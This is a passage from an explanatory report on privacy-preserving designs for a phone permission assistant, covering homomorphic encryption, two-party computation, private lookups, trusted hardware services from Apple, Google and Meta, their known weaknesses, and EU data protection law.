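In the example, the errors of 2, −1 and 1 grew to a total of 8. The phone rounds to the right answer as long as the total stays below 25. Multiplying by small known weights adds little error, but multiplying two encrypted values adds much more, because each value also multiplies the other's error. With the settings Yu and colleagues use, a ciphertext can go through at most 13 successive multiplications.

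After that, the server has to refresh the ciphertext with a procedure called bootstrapping. In effect, it runs the decryption using an encrypted copy of the key, which produces a less noisy ciphertext without revealing the content to the server. When Yu and colleagues ran a language model this way on a GPU, bootstrapping took 59% of the computing time per layer.

Comparisons are expensive because these schemes mainly add and multiply. ReLU, for example, turns negative numbers into zero, and no polynomial does exactly that. As Huang, Maeng and Suh (2026), in *Beyond Latency*, explain, the server has to use an approximation. Between −1 and 1, one simple option is

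$$0.09 + 0.5x + 0.47x^2$$

This gives 0.09 instead of 0 at $x = 0$, and 1.06 instead of 1 at $x = 1$. But at $x = 10$ it gives 52 instead of 10, so the developer has to know the range of values in advance. A more accurate polynomial needs more multiplications and therefore more bootstrapping.

The linear permission score avoids this problem because it needs only one comparison, which the phone makes after decryption. For a network with a hidden layer, the server could also send the intermediate values to the phone for comparison, but this would add a round trip per layer and reveal more of the model.

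A decision tree normally makes one comparison at each level, but a server that cannot see the path has to evaluate every decision node. *SoK: Can Fully Homomorphic Encryption Support General AI Computation?*, a 2025 survey, tests a complete tree with six levels of decisions, where the server has to evaluate all 63 decision nodes instead of six. The survey describes how the server can return one encrypted marker per leaf, of which only the correct leaf's marker decrypts to 1. If the inputs are already yes-or-no values, as many permission inputs are, the server can skip the comparisons and multiply the encrypted values along each path.

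Four schemes are in common use:

- BFV calculates exactly with whole numbers.
- BGV also calculates exactly with whole numbers but controls the noise differently.
- CKKS calculates approximately with decimal numbers, which suits neural networks.
- TFHE encrypts single bits or small numbers and can look up a value in a table while it refreshes a ciphertext, which makes comparisons cheaper but long sums slower.

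### Two-party computation on shares

Two-party computation can use the same kind of random shares as two-server aggregation. The parties add hidden numbers by adding their own shares, and multiplying a hidden number by a public one is just as easy. But the provider's weights are secret, so the parties also have to multiply two hidden numbers together.

For this they use a triple that someone has prepared in advance: two random numbers and their product, all split into shares. Suppose the hidden inputs are 3 and 4 and the triple is (2, 5, 10). Neither party knows any of these numbers. The parties combine their shares to reveal only the differences, 3 − 2 = 1 and 4 − 5 = −1. In general, if the inputs are $x$ and $y$, the triple is $(a, b, c)$ and the differences are $d = x - a$ and $e = y - b$, then

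$$xy = (a + d)(b + e) = c + db + ea + de$$

In this example, this is 10 + 5 − 2 − 1 = 12. Each party can compute its part from its own shares. If arithmetic wraps around at 100, the shares below give the parties 55 and 57, which add up to 112, and that wraps around to 12.

| | First party | Second party |
|---|---|---|
| Share of 2 | 60 | 42 |
| Share of 5 | 31 | 74 |
| Share of 10 | 85 | 25 |
| Calculation | 85 + 31 − 60 − 1 = 55 | 25 + 74 − 42 = 57 |

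The revealed differences don't expose the inputs because the triple is random. But the parties need a new triple for every multiplication. If they reused the 2 to hide an input of 7, they would reveal a difference of 5, and anyone could see that this input was 4 larger than the earlier one.

A separate dealer can prepare the triples, or the two parties can produce them together with a slower protocol. Comparisons require more messages because many protocols first convert the shares into shares of binary digits. Function secret sharing avoids most of these messages by giving the parties large single-use keys in advance. In one test by Huang and colleagues, 25,600 classifications by a small image network required about 3.8 terabytes of keys, or roughly 150 megabytes per classification.

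| | Homomorphic encryption | Two-party computation |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | One encrypted request and one encrypted reply | Messages throughout the calculation, plus preparation |
| Main source of delay | Computing on the server | Network round trips, or the transfer of keys |
| Who must not collude | Nobody, if only the user's devices hold the key | The two computing parties and any dealer |
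| Work for the phone | Encrypting and decrypting | Splitting and combining shares, or taking part throughout |

The phone can be one of the two parties. Ana then does not have to trust a second company, but her phone has to stay online and exchange every message. If two companies do the computation instead, the phone only sends the shares and collects the result, but the companies could pool their shares and read everything. Huang and colleagues point out that putting the servers in the same building makes the protocol fast but makes it harder to guarantee that their operators are independent, so they treat a long-distance connection as the normal case.

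### Measured costs

Huang and colleagues ran both methods on the same type of GPU and estimated network delays from the number and size of the messages. *Federated Inference* (2026) tested small neural networks on ordinary processors without network delay. For language models, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divided the encrypted calculation among several GPUs. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) generated text while the user's device stayed offline.

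In the table, "nearby" means a round trip of 0.02 milliseconds and "distant" means a round trip of 70 milliseconds, both at 1 gigabyte per second. These two-party times include preparation and come from the faster of two protocols. The times for homomorphic encryption cover the server's calculation.

| Model | Method and hardware | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 linear scores with 768 inputs each | Homomorphic encryption, server processor with 192 threads | 0.12 s | Yu and colleagues |
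| Small fully connected network | Two-party computation, ordinary processors | 0.07 to 0.13 s, depending on the test setting | *Federated Inference* |
| ResNet-20, an image network with 270,000 weights | Homomorphic encryption, one A6000 GPU | 1.7 s | Huang and colleagues |
| ResNet-20 | Two-party computation, one A6000 per party | 0.07 s nearby, 7.1 s distant | Huang and colleagues |
| BERT-Base, a language model with 110 million weights, reading 128 tokens | Homomorphic encryption, one or eight H100 GPUs | 15.0 s or 4.9 s | You and colleagues |
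| BERT-Base, reading 128 tokens | Two-party computation, one A6000 per party | 9.1 s nearby, 55 s distant | Huang and colleagues |
| Llama-3-8B, reading 128 private tokens | Homomorphic encryption, one or eight H100 GPUs | 94.5 s or 25.3 s | You and colleagues |
| Llama-3-8B, generating one token | Homomorphic encryption, one A100 GPU | 97 s | Yu and colleagues |
| GPT-2 small, generating one token with the user offline | Homomorphic encryption, one H100 GPU | 544 s, after 4,630 s for the prompt | Kanpak and Unat |

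A linear permission model needs only one score, so 0.12 seconds is more than enough, and the delay would hardly bother the user even with a distant server. Brandão and colleagues' permission network, with about 10,000 weights, is much smaller than ResNet-20, so it should take less than 1.7 seconds under homomorphic encryption, but nobody seems to have measured this.

Volume is a bigger problem than delay. Volunteers in a study by Mendes and colleagues received an average of 837 requests a day. A linear model that takes 0.12 seconds per request would use under two minutes of server time per user each day. A network like ResNet-20 would occupy a GPU for 24 minutes, at a cost of about $1.40 if a GPU costs $0.001 per second, as Huang and colleagues assume. Llama-3-8B would occupy an H100 for 22 hours. As with a language model on the phone, storing the answers to repeated requests would reduce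 the server time needed.

A permission assistant can at least avoid generating long texts. Llama's first output token can be "allow" or "deny", so nearly all the time goes to processing the prompt. But a 128-token prompt has room for only a short privacy statement and a description of the request, not for the screenshots that Groschupp and colleagues considered.

Kanpak and Unat's GPT-2 small took more than five times as long per token as Yu and colleagues' Llama-3-8B, even though it has far fewer weights. One likely reason is that Kanpak and Unat's server also selects each token under encryption, whereas most other systems need the user's device to take part each time the model produces a token. Yu and colleagues also added up measurements of the model's parts instead of timing a complete run.

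In two-party computation, the distance between servers can matter more than processor speed. On the fastest connections Huang and colleagues considered, one protocol took 5.2 seconds to run BERT-Base between nearby servers and 182 seconds between distant ones. The difference equals the time taken by about 2,500 round trips. Processing 128 requests together produced 51 times as many answers per second on the distant connection, because the requests shared the round trips. Batching therefore suits a provider that analyses many apps overnight, but not a user who needs a single answer quickly.

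Homomorphic encryption has improved quickly. Huang and colleagues estimated 149 seconds for BERT-Base on an A6000, which had too little memory to run the whole model. You and colleagues needed 15 seconds on one H100, with newer software as well as a faster GPU. Encrypted computing is still far slower than ordinary computing. According to *EncFormer* (2026), which combines both methods, BERT-Base takes about 4.5 milliseconds without encryption and roughly 30,000 times as long with it.

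The approximations don't necessarily make the model less accurate. When Yu and colleagues replaced Llama's functions with polynomials, its accuracy in judging whether two sentences mean the same thing was 71.6%, compared with 71.3% for the original.

### Looking up an app without revealing it

Often the phone needs only one fact from the server, such as an app's risk rating. Private information retrieval is a way to fetch an entry from a table without revealing which one. Suppose three apps have the ratings 4, 9 and 2, and Ana wants the second. Her phone sends an encrypted 0, 1 and 0, and the server computes

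$$4 \cdot 0 + 9 \cdot 1 + 2 \cdot 0 = 9$$

The result is still encrypted, so only Ana's phone can read the 9. The calculation is another linear score, with the ratings as weights. The server has to include every row, because leaving one out would show that Ana did not want it. The work therefore grows with the size of the table.

Apple uses such lookups for caller identification, business information in Mail, and Enhanced Visual Search, which recognises landmarks in photos, according to a 2025 talk by the company. In practice, the talk explains, the system must handle tens of thousands of queries per second, keep messages under 1 megabyte, and use only a few megabytes of storage on the phone. For photos, the phone uses private nearest neighbour search, which finds the most similar entry in a database instead of an exact match. Only the user's devices have the decryption key, as 9to5Mac notes.

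Other companies can use the method too. Truecaller, a service that identifies unknown callers, built its iPhone version on Apple's caller lookup. Before that, users had to run a shortcut that took a screenshot of the incoming call and read the number from it. Looking up a caller's name without revealing the number is very similar to looking up an app's rating without revealing the app.

A permission assistant could use private lookup instead of running a language model under encryption. When Ana installs an app, her phone would privately fetch the app's entry from a precomputed table like the one described earlier, without downloading the whole table. With 42 apps, the average in Achara and colleagues' study, her phone would make 42 lookups plus occasional updates, instead of requesting hundreds of encrypted decisions a day.

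Downloading the whole table is simpler if it covers only a few thousand apps. But a table of ratings for two million apps, at 100 bytes each, would take up 200 megabytes and change constantly, so private lookup makes more sense.

Encryption hides the content of a lookup but not the fact that it took place. If Ana's phone sends one right after she downloads an app, a provider that also runs the app store can guess which app it concerns. The phone can make this harder by waiting a random amount of time before each lookup, or by sending lookups on a fixed schedule whether it needs them or not.

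Users may also want to decide whether their phone sends any data. Kun, who has collected public reactions to homomorphic encryption, notes that Apple turned on Enhanced Visual Search by default. A privacy assistant should ask before sending any, because its purpose is to respect such choices.

### What encryption does not prevent

Repeated queries can reveal the provider's model. In the taxi example, a user who can choose the inputs needs only four queries. The input (0, 0, 0) returns the offset, −1. The input (1, 0, 0) returns 1, so the first weight is 2, and two more queries reveal the others. The server cannot recognise this pattern because it cannot read the inputs. It can limit the number of queries per user, or return only "allow" or "deny", but returning only the decision requires a computationally intensive encrypted comparison. Copying a larger model takes many more queries.

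The answers can also reveal something about the people whose decisions were used to train the model. Homomorphic encryption protects Ana's request, but she receives the same output she would get without encryption, and she can use it to test whether a particular person's data was in the training data. The provider has to limit this leak during training, for instance with differential privacy.

CKKS carries an additional risk because its results still contain some of the noise. In the toy example, the phone decrypts 108 before rounding it to 2. Someone who has the server's reply and learns the exact 108 can work out that 922 times the key must end in 406, so the key must be 123 or 623. A phone that uses CKKS should therefore never send the full decrypted number back to the provider, even in an error report.

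A malicious server is a more serious problem for Ana. Yu and colleagues assume an honest-but-curious server, but a malicious one could return any score, because computing on encrypted data doesn't require permission from the person who encrypted it. In two-party computation, a party can change a result from 12 to 17 by adding 5 to its share, unless the protocol includes extra checks.

Wrong answers can even expose the hidden input. Suppose the provider replaces the weights with (0, 0, 2) and leaves the offset at −1. The score is then 1 if Ana has allowed a similar request before and −1 if she has not. The provider cannot decrypt the score, but if it also owns the requesting app, it can see whether the assistant grants access, which reveals that encrypted input.

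Ana's phone can make such cheating riskier by mixing in test requests whose correct answers an independent auditor has published. The server can't tell them from real requests. If one request in 20 is a test and the server falsifies one answer in 100, 837 requests a day would expose a false answer about every two or three days on average. A server that cheats only once would probably escape detection. Cryptographic proofs of correct computation can catch even a single false answer, but they require more computation. A safeguard that requires less is a local rule that no server can override, such as always asking Ana before giving an app access to the microphone.

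### The assumptions behind the security

In the toy scheme, an attacker who knew an input and its error could find the key with ordinary algebra. When the errors are unknown, finding the key becomes a problem called learning with errors, which cryptographers believe is infeasible to solve if the key is long enough. Most practical schemes use a version called ring learning with errors, which arranges the numbers as polynomials. This makes the calculations faster but gives attackers more structure to exploit.

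Apple's open-source library uses BFV and relies on the ring version of the problem. *Announcing Swift Homomorphic Encryption* describes the problem as quantum resistant and specifies 128-bit post-quantum security for caller lookup. This means the best known attack should take roughly $2^{128}$ steps, even with a quantum computer.

In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that weakens the theoretical case for this assumption. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, explains that the algorithm solves some versions of ring learning with errors in quasi-polynomial time. If $n$ is the degree of the polynomials, the time grows roughly as

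$$n^{O(\log n)}$$

This growth is much slower than cryptographers had expected, so larger polynomials add less security against quantum computers than they had believed. The attack is still far from practical, since CIRG estimates that it would take far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations against the smallest versions of the US post-quantum standards. Anthropic found no better attack with ordinary computers on mainstream systems of this kind, though CIRG mentions separate work that slightly improves such attacks in theory.

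Neither CIRG nor Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, assesses homomorphic encryption. Ryan explains that the US standards are safe for now partly because they use polynomials of degree 256 to 1,024, while the attack needs extremely large degrees. Yu and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both use degree 65,536, so the reassurance about the standards does not automatically extend to homomorphic encryption, which needs its own estimate. The larger degree does not mean that anyone can break their encryption, since the attack's difficulty also depends on other settings and it needs a large quantum computer.

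In December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) stated that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithm and said that the findings do not affect the US post-quantum standards, pose no immediate threat to the public and are unrelated to Anthropic's earlier papers. The statement does not mention homomorphic encryption or multi-party computation, so it is not evidence that either is broken or safe.

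Two-party computation rests on different assumptions, mainly that the two parties do not collude. A single share is random, so no computer, however powerful, can extract the input from it. Protocols that generate triples or keys also rely on cryptography to do so, and the shares have to travel over encrypted connections. An eavesdropper who broke the encryption on the connections to both parties could add the shares and read the request, so post-quantum encryption would be a sensible precaution.

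CIRG recommends designing systems so that engineers can replace a scheme quickly. This protects future requests, but if someone stores Ana's encrypted requests today and a practical attack appears in ten years, a new key will not protect those old requests. Her phone should therefore send only what the model needs, even if it encrypts everything it sends.

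## Is trusted hardware a workable alternative to computing on encrypted data?

Trusted hardware is a workable alternative, and for large language models it is the only one fast enough for everyday use. The server decrypts the request only inside a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of the processor designed to keep the machine's operator out. Apple, Google and Meta run AI services this way. Users still have to trust the chip maker, anyone who can physically reach the server, and the approved program.

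### How the phone checks the server

Suppose Ana's assistant needs a large model's help with an unusual request, so it has to send the model her privacy statement and a description of what is on her screen. A typical system works as follows.

1. The server's processor reserves memory for one program and encrypts it with a key that stays inside the chip. The rest of the machine can start or stop the program but sees only encrypted memory.
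2. As the program loads, the processor computes its measurement. This is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one byte of the program changes.
3. The program creates a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to it, and a private key, which stays in the isolated memory and decrypts such messages.
4. The processor signs a statement containing the measurement, the public key and a random number chosen by Ana's phone. The chip maker's certificate shows that the signature comes from a genuine chip. This step is called remote attestation.
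5. The phone checks the signature and the random number, then looks for the measurement in a public list of approved programs.
6. If everything matches, the phone encrypts the request with a one-time key, and encrypts that key with the program's public key. Only the approved program can now read the request.

The list has to be public, or the provider could approve a special version for Ana alone. Providers therefore use a transparency log, to which they can add entries but from which they cannot secretly remove any. Many logs combine the entries' hashes in a tree. With four entries, the top of the tree is

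$$\text{root} = H\big(H(h_1, h_2),\, H(h_3, h_4)\big)$$

To prove that the third entry is in the log, the provider sends $h_4$ and $H(h_1, h_2)$, and the phone recomputes the root. In a log of a million entries, such a proof needs about 20 hashes. If the provider altered an old entry, the log would no longer match the roots that outsiders had saved.

An outsider can download a logged program, compute its hash and confirm that it is the version phones accept. If the source code is public and always compiles to the same file, the outsider can also check that the program matches the source. But logging a program does not prove that it is free of flaws. Under the rules in Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple has up to 90 days after logging a version to publish the software, so a harmful version could serve users for weeks before anyone outside examined it, although it would leave permanent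 evidence.

### Three services in late 2026

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for an iPhone. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) presents Private Processing as a way to offer AI features without giving the company access to people's messages. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a similar service for Gemini models.

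| | Apple | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the phone sends | The prompt, the choice of model and its settings | A request, possibly with audio or screen content | WhatsApp messages, for example a batch to summarise |
| What the server keeps | Nothing after the response | Nothing after the session, but Google plans a lasting memory | Nothing after the session |
| What outsiders can inspect | All production software, some source code and a simulated server | A public record of the server software and a technical description | Logs of the software and of hashes of the model's prompts |
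| Independent audits | How Apple prepares its servers | System design, encrypted connections and relay | Two security reviews |

In all three services, an outside company relays the traffic to hide the phone's internet address from the provider. For Meta, Fastly runs the relay and Cloudflare maintains the logs, according to one of the two reviews, NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025).

Apple gives outsiders the most resources for examining its system, including tools for testing a simulated server on a Mac and rewards for finding flaws. It also commissioned a narrower audit of its controls for provisioning servers. Those controls matter for detecting tampered hardware, but the audit provides little evidence about whether the AI service leaks data.

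In June 2026, Apple began extending the service to Google's data centres, which use Nvidia graphics processors. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that Apple still controls the software and records the hardware in a public-style ledger that nobody can alter unnoticed. For components that could leak user data, attestation relies on at least two independent vendors, so a key stolen from one vendor should not be enough to make a phone accept a false attestation. Apple planned to phase in all the protections over the summer, so the first users had fewer.

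Google's service was harder to verify at launch. The phone checked only the first server it contacted, and Google's internal systems verified the rest. Outsiders could see hashes of the programs but could not yet inspect the attestation evidence. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* that, by September 2026, Google had published new audit results and a tamper-proof record of its server software.

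The earlier audit by NCC Group (2025) took 100 person-days and covered much of the system built around the trusted hardware, but it excluded the AMD-based hardware platform that isolates the data. The auditors also found that, under certain conditions, timing differences in the relay could reveal who sent a request. According to The Hacker News' *Google launches Private AI Compute* (2025), Google considers the risk low because traffic from many users hides these differences.

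Google's planned memory would matter most for a privacy assistant. The server would store a user's past context, encrypted with keys that only the user's devices hold. For each request, the trusted program would briefly decrypt the context, use it and encrypt it again. Ana could then use the same assistant on her phone and laptop. But a flaw in this service could expose years of her history the next time she asked a question, rather than only the requests being processed, as in a service without memory. A permission assistant gains little from taking that risk, since the counters it needs fit easily on a phone.

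### Speed and model size

Inside a trusted execution environment, the model computes on unencrypted data, so the extra work comes mainly from encrypting memory and the data that moves between chips. In a 2024 benchmark by the company Phala Network, Nvidia's protected mode slowed typical language-model queries on an H100 by less than 7%. Homomorphic encryption made the much smaller BERT-Base model roughly 30,000 times slower.

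Memory and the choice of processor still limit some systems. Tandon (2026) reports that Google's trusted analysis of phone data ran only on ordinary processors, with a four-billion-weight model and up to about 100,000 inputs per batch, and that models above 20 billion weights were a significant challenge. Google's Private AI Compute avoids this limit by running on the company's own AI chips (TPUs), in a hardened platform that Google describes as comparable to a typical trusted execution environment. In November 2026, TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reported on Google's first confidential TPU, which works alongside AMD processors.

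### Learning from many phones

Google also uses trusted hardware to combine data from phones. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, describe the system for statistics, and Daly and colleagues adapted it to train the Gboard keyboard models. For permission decisions, it would work like this:

1. Ana's phone gets a public key from a key service that itself runs in trusted hardware. The phone checks that the service's software is in a public log.
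2. The phone encrypts her decisions and attaches a policy naming the programs that may process them. The policy must also be in the log.
3. When a server asks for the decryption key, the key service checks the server's measurement against the policy. It releases the key only if they match.
4. The approved program trains the model and adds noise. Only the noisy result leaves the trusted hardware.

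*Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes an earlier application, in which a language model sorts transcripts from Google's Recorder app into topics. Google receives only noisy totals, with a privacy budget of 1 per user. A developer can change the question the model answers, but even a question designed to single out one person would reveal little, because the noise applies to every answer. The same method could show why users of a permission assistant refuse requests, without anyone reading their reasons.

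The system also has to stop the operator from repeatedly running the same training round, because averaging the results would remove the noise. Daly and colleagues describe a program that releases a model every ten rounds and saves its progress after each round. If it crashes in round 206, it may resume from any point saved after rounds 200 to 205, but not from an earlier one, because it would then release the model from round 200 a second time with different noise.

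A malicious server cannot leave out the noise, as it could with secure aggregation, because outsiders can check that the only permitted program adds it. Training an English keyboard model also took three weeks instead of two months.

The drawback is that phones now upload encrypted raw data instead of only model updates. Anyone who breaks the hardware's protection gets the decisions themselves. Google's key service limits the damage by letting keys expire, for example after 30 days, but it enforces this only on a best-effort basis. Meta's Papaya system, which Daly and colleagues mention, instead computes updates on the phones and combines them in trusted hardware. This seems a better fit for a permission model, because a break would expose only updates and the model is small enough for any phone to train.

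### Flaws in approved programs

Attestation proves which program is running, but not that the program is secure. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a flaw in the software that prepares Apple's servers when they start. Someone who controlled a server's configuration could write files with full system privileges and redirect operating data to an outside machine. The researcher found the flaw with tools Apple provides and received $150,000. The case supports Apple's policy of openness, but also shows that a phone can accept a vulnerable server because the server's software matches the log.

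Before Meta launched its service, the security firm Trail of Bits spent 12 weeks reviewing it. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues, eight of them severe. One was that the attestation was not guaranteed to be fresh, so someone who had stolen a server's keys might have been able to keep presenting an old, valid statement. This is why Ana's phone sends a new random number each time.

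Meta has since fixed the vulnerabilities that undermined the service's privacy, according to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026). The firm mainly warns about data that a program reads but the measurement does not cover, such as a configuration file. An operator who can change this data may be able to make the approved program behave differently without changing its measurement.

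### What the operator can observe from outside

Even a correct program can leak data through side channels such as timing, memory use and message length. Encryption usually does not hide how long a message is. If the server sends Ana's phone an encrypted "allow" or "deny", an observer can tell which it sent because "allow" is one character longer. The assistant can prevent this leak by making all replies the same length.

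Google's engineers found less obvious leaks in their own system. *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks* (Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues, 2026) considers an insider who submits data from fake users, so that only one contribution is unknown. In one example, the program counts combinations of app and operating system, then sends the encrypted counts to another server before adding any noise. The message was 190 bytes long if the real user's combination was already present and 217 bytes if it was new, so the insider could learn something about that user without decrypting anything.

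In a similar attack, anyone with remote access to the host machine can use standard tools to see when the program needs more memory to store a new combination. Bell-Clark and colleagues now add a random amount of padding to the messages and propose making the memory grow at partly random times. They have no complete defence yet against an insider who observes when servers communicate or which parts of memory a program uses.

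### Physical access and the chip maker

Physical attacks can defeat attestation. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on recent Intel and AMD server processors. The attacker needs administrator rights and physical access to install a device that costs less than $1,000 and records traffic between the processor and its memory. These processors encrypt the same data at the same memory address identically each time, and the researchers used the resulting patterns to recover secret keys.

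Some of the stolen keys are used to sign attestations. With such a key, an attacker can run any program on unprotected hardware and produce a signed statement that the program is the approved one. The attack also undermined the attestation of Nvidia's protected graphics processors. Intel and AMD responded that their products are not designed to withstand physical attacks of this kind.

That answer may satisfy a company that rents servers and trusts the data centre, but it is less reassuring for Ana because the provider she wants protection from may own the data centre.

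Apple includes physical attackers in its threat model. It photographs server components in high resolution during manufacturing, fits tamper switches, and has an outside observer monitor the checks made at the data centre. Apple also makes it hard for an attacker to direct a particular person's requests to a compromised server. The phone encrypts each request for only a few servers, and the system that suggests those servers does not receive the sender's identity.

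This protects occasional users better than frequent ones. Suppose a service has 10,000 servers and each request is readable by a random ten. One compromised server could then read one request in 1,000. If Ana's assistant sent all of the 837 requests a day that volunteers' phones averaged, the chance that the server could read at least one of them would be

$$1 - 0.999^{837} \approx 57\%$$

The attacker would not know in advance whose request it was, but a privacy statement or a list of apps in it could identify the user. The assistant should therefore send as few requests as possible.

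The chip maker is harder to guard against, because the whole check is based on its certificates. A reader quoted by InfoQ (2025) points out that a manufacturer could share access to its keys, willingly or under compulsion. For its own servers, Apple designs the chip, writes the software, certifies the machines and runs the service, so someone who distrusts Apple has to rely on outside researchers to notice abuse. The version in Google's data centres divides these roles among several companies, which makes secret abuse by one of them harder but gives attackers more components to target.

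### Does trusted hardware remove the need for trust?

Supporters argue that trusted hardware is the only practical way to run a large model privately in the cloud, and the measured speeds support this for models with billions of weights. But homomorphic encryption computes a simple permission score in a fraction of a second and does not require trust in the server's hardware.

Critics reply that trusted hardware moves trust instead of removing it. Some of its developers agree. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) describes a shift of trust from the server's operator to the hardware and to code that outsiders can audit. The shift is still useful. On an ordinary server, one employee with the right password may be able to read Ana's requests without anyone outside knowing, but on trusted hardware that employee would need a flaw in the approved program, a side channel that reveals data or physical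 access to the machine.

Publishing code protects users little if nobody examines it. Apple's software attracts researchers because the company is famous and pays well for reports of flaws. A small provider of privacy assistants could rent protected servers and build on OpenPCC, an open-source framework for private AI services, but it would probably have to pay for regular audits. Its users should check that these audits cover the hardware platform and configuration as well as the program.

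## What does data protection law require of the design?

EU law requires the provider of a privacy assistant to build data protection into the system from the start and, by default, to process only the personal data needed for each purpose. It does not prescribe federated learning, encryption or any other technique. The assistant can refuse a request on a user's behalf, but it cannot give valid consent for the user.

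The main law is the GDPR. It places most duties on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. A processor handles data on a controller's behalf and has fewer duties.

### Protection by design and by default

Article 25 of the GDPR requires the controller to take measures that put principles such as data minimisation into practice, both when planning a system and when running it. When choosing these measures, the controller may weigh the state of the art, the cost and the risks to people. The default settings must also limit processing to what each purpose needs. This limit covers how much data the system collects, what it does with them, how long it keeps them and who can see them. Fines for breaches can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

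For a permission assistant, this weighing favours local processing. Because a small classifier on the phone can predict people's choices well, a provider that uploads every decision would struggle to show that it needs to. Logging the user's location by default would also be hard to defend, since location data barely improved predictions. The case for local processing is weaker for large language models, which many phones cannot run. A regulator might instead ask whether the provider could have used trusted hardware at a reasonable cost.

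According to Morel and Fischer-Hübner, the default rule requires a new user's settings to start at the highest level of protection, and an assistant that loosens them without involving the user may conflict with Article 25. Giving everyone the permissive profile that suited most of Liu and colleagues' participants would spare users many prompts, but it is safer to start with strict settings and recommend that profile.

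A provider that is a controller must also inform users when the assistant collects their data. Morel and colleagues list what users should be told, including the purposes, the categories of data and the logic behind automated decisions. They expect most privacy assistants to fall outside the EU AI Act's high-risk category, with possible exceptions for assistants that set permissions for safety-critical apps.

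### Who is responsible?

| Design | Likely controller | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Central training and decisions | The provider | Full duties for every user's record |
| Local decisions, starting model from volunteers | The provider, for the volunteers' data only | Few or no duties towards ordinary users |
| Federated learning | The provider, for training on the phones and for the updates | Needs a legal basis although the decisions stay on the phones |
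| Encrypted requests or trusted hardware | The provider, with any cloud company usually a processor | Encryption reduces the risk but does not remove the duties |

The local design benefits from the GDPR's household exemption, which covers what a person does "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". If Ana's phone stores her decisions and uses them to answer her own prompts, she has no duties under the GDPR. A provider that neither receives the data nor uses them for its own ends is probably not the controller of those data.

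The exemption covers Ana but not the companies that supply her tools. If the assistant sends crash reports that identify her, or stores a backup that the provider can read, the provider needs a legal basis for that processing. The exemption also ends when personal use extends into public space. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the EU's Court of Justice refused it to a woman who had published details about fellow parish volunteers on an open web page. In *Ryneš* (2014), it refused it to a man whose home security camera also filmed the street. Ana's assistant may therefore examine photos of her friends for her own use, but the exemption would not cover publishing what it finds. If her employer chose the assistant for her work phone, the employer would normally be a controller.

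Article 25 of the GDPR binds controllers, while the preamble only encourages software makers to take data protection into account. The maker of a fully local assistant may therefore have no duty under Article 25, even though its next update could start uploading data. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act partly fills this gap by requiring digital products to process only the data they need for their intended purpose. Its main obligations are due to apply from December 2027.

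In federated learning, the provider cannot rely on Ana's exemption, because it decides what the phones train and uses the result in its own product. The *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Spanish data protection authority, stresses that decentralisation does not exempt providers. Even the training on each phone needs a legal basis, clear information for the user, data minimisation and security. An organisation can also be a controller without having access to the data, as the Court of Justice held, for example, in a 2018 case about door-to-door preaching by Jehovah's Witnesses.

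The ePrivacy Directive also makes consent hard to avoid. Under Article 5(3), anyone who stores or reads information on a user's device, personal or not, needs consent unless this is strictly necessary for a service the user has requested. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, says in its guidelines that the rule covers results that software computes on the device and then sends back. A model update fits that description. Improving the model for everyone is hardly necessary to answer Ana's prompts, so the provider should ask for her consent before her phone joins the training.

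Records of some decisions need stronger protection. In a 2023 case involving Meta, the Court of Justice held that data about someone's use of apps can count as sensitive if it reveals, for example, their health or sexual orientation. A log of requests from dating or health apps could meet that test, and the provider would then usually need the user's explicit consent, meaning an express statement.

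A provider that already holds users' decisions cannot freely reuse them for training either. The Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection (IMY) examined a plan to train a model on case files. It found many reasons not to treat the training as compatible with the original purpose, but said the training could be lawful if people were informed and could opt out. By analogy, a provider that collected Ana's decisions in order to answer her prompts should tell her before using them to train a model for others, and let her refuse.

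Suppliers can also be controllers or processors. In a report from June 2026, IMY concludes that selling or installing hardware does not normally make a company either one, but that moving a customer's databases to a new server can. *Influence on data of companies working with AI is key*, a summary by the news service MLex, adds that a company that fine-tunes a model with personal data on its own initiative is the controller. A chip maker would therefore normally have no duties towards Ana, but a model supplier that used her prompts to improve its product would have some.

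### When is a record of choices personal data?

Information is personal data if it relates to a person whom someone can identify by means they are reasonably likely to use. A list of "allow" and "deny" answers may qualify, since the Court of Justice ruled in March 2024 that a similar record can be personal data. The case concerned IAB Europe, an advertising trade association whose rules set out how websites should record cookie choices. The choices are encoded in a string of characters that websites pass to advertising companies.

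The Court held that this string is personal data if someone can link it to an identifier, such as the IP address of the user's device, even if IAB Europe needs its members' help to make the link. The association could also share responsibility for recording users' choices because it had set the rules, but not automatically for what other companies later did with those choices. A permission assistant's log is more clearly personal data than the string because it is stored under a user account.

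Data in which codes replace names can be personal for one organisation and not for another. In *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), an EU agency that handles failing banks had collected comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors. It replaced their names with codes and sent the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which did not have the key. The Court held that whether coded data are personal for a recipient depends on whether the recipient could reasonably identify the people. The data remained personal for the agency, which held the key. Its duty to tell people who would receive their data therefore depended on its own ability to identify them when it collected the comments, rather than on Deloitte's.

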